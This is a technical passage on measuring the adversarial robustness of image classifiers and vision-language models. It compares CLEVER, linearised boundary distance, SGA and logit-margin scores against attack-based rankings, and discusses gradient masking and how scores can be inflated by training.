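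The transfer protocol is the cleanest test because its settings are fixed before it scores any target network. It is also the only practical protocol of the three that can score a network without reference to the others in its group.

### CLEVER and the linearised distance

Other scores need no attack because they estimate the boundary distance itself. The simplest is ρ̃(x), which doesn't account for changes in the gradient between x and the boundary.

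Weng and colleagues derive a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the predicted class's lead over another class by L, the fastest rate at which that lead changes within a neighbourhood of the input. Their CLEVER score estimates L from the gradients at random points in that neighbourhood.

In the original experiments, the method drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image. It computed the length of the lead's gradient at every point and kept the largest value from each batch. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed. Fitting a distribution with a finite upper end to the 500 maxima gives an estimate L̂ of the largest possible gradient length, including values that no sample reached. The score for one rival class is

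min(lead / L̂, R),

where R is the radius of the neighbourhood. The score against all classes is the smallest of these values.

CLEVER takes much more computation than ρ̃(x). One batch for a ResNet-50 took 5.0 seconds on the graphics card that Weng and colleagues used. They found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough. At that speed, 50 batches take about four minutes for one image and one rival class.

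Because L̂ is an estimate, the score is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. If an attack finds a perturbation shorter than the score, the score is too high for that image. For MobileNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack found such a perturbation for at most 4% of images under the Euclidean norm. For Inception-v3, the share was between 15% and 25%, depending on the target class, though Weng and colleagues report that the differences between the score and the perturbation's length were fairly small.

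The score can also be much too low. For ResNet-50 with randomly chosen target classes, the CLEVER score averaged 0.299, while the attack's perturbations averaged 0.647. The true distance could be anywhere between the two, or below the score.

### How well the scores rank networks

Wang and colleagues compared SGA with both distance estimates, using a version of CLEVER with far fewer samples. Ranking the 14 classifiers in the second row of the table below took 18 seconds with SGA, 27 seconds with ρ̃(x) and 239 seconds with CLEVER. Each table cell gives the pairwise agreement with PGD, first for photographs of faces and then of places.

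| Group | SGA, uncalibrated | SGA, transfer | CLEVER | Linearised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 classifiers, Euclidean attack | 97%, 96% | 96%, 94% | 87%, 89% | 86%, 89% |
| 14 classifiers, maximum-norm attack | 87%, 87% | 79%, 81% | 80%, 85% | 72%, 80% |
| 7 vision-language models | 80%, 77% | 77%, 80% | 74%, 73% | 78%, 71% |
| 5 large vision-language models | 76%, 70% | 83%, 77% | 41%, 45% | 63%, 56% |

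The vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with written class descriptions. The large vision-language models answer questions about an image in words. The attacks on both groups also used the maximum norm.

The first group shows how well SGA ranks similarly trained networks. Twelve of its 13 members are ResNets of three sizes, each adversarially trained at four perturbation sizes, and the last is an ordinary ResNet-50. The PGD order follows the training perturbation size exactly, and at each perturbation size the larger networks are more robust. SGA agrees with the PGD order on somewhat more pairs than the roughly 92% expected from ranking the networks by training perturbation size alone and breaking ties at random.

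The second group is a harder test because it mixes convolutional networks and transformers from several research teams. SGA had the highest agreement when settings were chosen on the same networks, but with settings fixed in advance it fell slightly behind CLEVER on faces and clearly behind on places. One network in this group has no robustness, which makes it easy to rank, and it accounts for 13 of the 91 pairs. If SGA always ranked it last, SGA's agreement on faces under the transfer protocol would be only about 76% for the remaining pairs.

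Averaged over all four groups, uncalibrated SGA beat the linearised distance, the best of the other methods, by 9.4 percentage points. Part of this advantage comes from the large vision-language models. Their free-form answers have no fixed list of logits and no rival class, so Wang and colleagues had to invent a substitute for the predicted class's lead over its rival. For the other three groups, the averages are 87.3% for uncalibrated SGA, 84.6% for transfer SGA, 81.3% for CLEVER and 79.4% for the linearised distance.

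To check that edges matter, Wang and colleagues randomly shuffled the gradient values among pixels, using the same shuffle for every network. Average agreement fell from 83.7% to 62.1%, so their positions contribute to agreement. On photographs of faces, however, it fell only from 97% to 89% for the first group and from 87% to 80% for the second.

In these two cases, about four fifths of the agreement above chance remained, although the gradients no longer followed the image. Gradient size may explain some of this. Under the fixed-threshold rule, a network with small gradients keeps fewer entries, which changes its edge map. Wang and colleagues note that this rule depends on scale but did not measure how much this dependence contributed.

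They also report that SGA worked less well within groups of ViT and XCiT transformers, whose gradients are fragmented, and that they found no visual rule for choosing good probes. Uncalibrated SGA misranked one vision-language model, usually placing it fifth of seven, whichever photographs they used, although it ranked first under PGD.

The choice of settings can also determine which of two similarly robust networks ranks higher. When Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack for the second group, the order of three pairs of networks reversed. On faces, uncalibrated SGA matched the AutoAttack order in 99% of the comparisons of these pairs, while the oracle, which was tuned to the PGD order, matched the PGD order in 85%.

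### Finding fragile images from the logits

A ranking of networks does not show which images a network is fragile on. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses the logit margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits, to identify these images. Computing the margin requires only a forward pass and no gradient.

A network is margin-consistent if the logit margin ranks all images in the same order as their distances to the decision boundary. Margin consistency is provably necessary and sufficient for a margin threshold to separate fragile images from robust ones perfectly at every perturbation size. If the margin ranks two images in the wrong order, no threshold can put both on the correct side at a perturbation size between their boundary distances.

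When the rival class has the second-highest logit, the margin is the numerator of ρ̃(x). Within one network, the margin can therefore replace the linearised distance if the gradient's length varies little between images. Margins are not comparable between networks, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles every margin without moving the boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained CIFAR networks under the maximum norm. They estimated boundary distances with FAB, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two orders agreed. They counted an image as fragile if its distance was at most 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. They also set a threshold that flags 95% of the fragile images and counted how many robust images it flags.

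| Networks | Kendall's τ | Robust images flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| 2 other CIFAR-10 networks | 0.28 and 0.43 | 83% for both |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| 5 ImageNet networks | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25% to 36% |

A τ of 0.8 means that the margin orders about 90% of image pairs correctly. By contrast, Etmann and colleagues found no pointwise link for alignment on ImageNet, although the training methods and norms differ between the two results.

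Using the margin can also reduce the computation needed to measure robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 images, used them to find the margin threshold that matched a given perturbation size, and then applied that threshold to all 10,000 test images. This gave accurate estimates for the margin-consistent networks but not for the two exceptions.

The two exceptions come from two studies of training methods designed to increase the boundary distance directly. Ngnawé and colleagues do not claim that this caused the failure. In their Euclidean tests, a network from one of these two studies had a τ of 0.66, the lowest of ten but far from a complete failure. Low robustness does not explain the failure either, since one of the exceptions had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in their study.

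For both exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues recovered part of the missing information by training a small additional network to predict boundary distance from the classifier's internal features. They trained it on 5,000 images whose distances had been measured with an attack. The network raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one exception and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The score then needs attacks to prepare the training data, but not to score each new image.

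A large margin guarantees neither a correct prediction nor robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the margin to choose which images to test with a thorough attack or formal verification.

### Gradient masking

All of these scores can fail when a network's behaviour at the image does not indicate that a boundary is nearby. In gradient masking, the gradient is too small, points in an unhelpful direction or does not exist, so attacks that follow it fail even though a small adversarial perturbation exists.

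For example, suppose that changing two pixels of an image by a and b gives a two-class network the score

s = 1 − 0.01·b − 20·relu(a − 0.1).

At the image, the score is 1 and the gradient is (0, −0.01), so the linearised distance is 100. An attack that starts at the image and follows the gradient changes only the second pixel. But raising the first pixel by 0.15 brings the score to zero, because the score falls steeply once a exceeds 0.1.

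CLEVER does better here because some of its random points fall in the steep region, where the gradient's length is about 20. This gives a score of 1/20 = 0.05, which is a correct lower bound. But in an image with thousands of pixel values, a steep region can be so small that random sampling misses it.

Masking can also come from a processing step without a useful derivative. If a network rounds all pixel values before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To handle such steps, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, combined CLEVER with a technique called BPDA and demonstrated the method on a 121-layer network for ImageNet. BPDA keeps the original step when computing the network's output but replaces it with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. For rounding, the approximation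 could be a function that leaves the pixels unchanged.

Masking also makes a score harder to validate. SGA and PGD both use the loss gradient, so a masked network could look robust under both, and the agreement between them would remain high. AutoAttack is a better check because it includes a gradient-free attack, but Wang and colleagues used it only for the 14 classifiers in the second group. Nearly all the networks in their study were adversarially trained, which makes severe masking less likely than in a collection of untested defences.

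### Training a network to score well

A score that tracks robustness in existing networks can stop tracking it once developers train networks to raise the score. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for higher structural alignment may also make a network more robust, but they did not test this. Earlier experiments, in which alignment penalties increased robustness, partly support their suggestion.

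Ranking networks by an alignment score requires that robustness rise with the score and that networks with the same score be about equally robust, however they were trained. Cosine alignment and Δx alignment don't meet the second requirement on MNIST, where networks trained with an alignment penalty scored higher than PGD-trained ones but were less robust.

SGA has the same weakness because it ignores the lead. Suppose a two-class network has a lead of 5 at an image and a gradient of length 10, so the linearised distance is 0.5. Subtracting 4 from the score reduces the lead to 1 and the distance to 0.1. The direction of the loss gradient stays the same, so SGA does not change under the retention rules that ignore gradient length. A developer would have no reason to make this change, which would also cause errors on other images, but training that rewards only SGA would do nothing to prevent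 the lead from shrinking.

Adding the same edge-following function to every logit can inflate some alignment scores, but not SGA, because SGA uses the loss gradient.

The saliency-map version of the edge penalty in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* produced gradients that changed sign rapidly along the image's edges, but it did not make the network robust. If SGA keeps only the largest gradient entries, these sign changes could produce strong edges in the right places, and the network could score high despite not being robust. Nobody appears to have tested SGA on such a network.

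Training can also inflate the distance estimates. Optimising for a large ρ̃(x) can shrink the gradient at the image while leaving it large farther away, as in the masking example. CLEVER is harder to inflate this way because it samples a whole neighbourhood, but a network could still have steep regions where random points rarely fall.

Wang and colleagues recommend using SGA to screen networks before running full attacks. If developers know that a gradient score will decide which networks pass, evaluators also need to attack some of the high-scoring networks, and at least one of those attacks should work without gradients.
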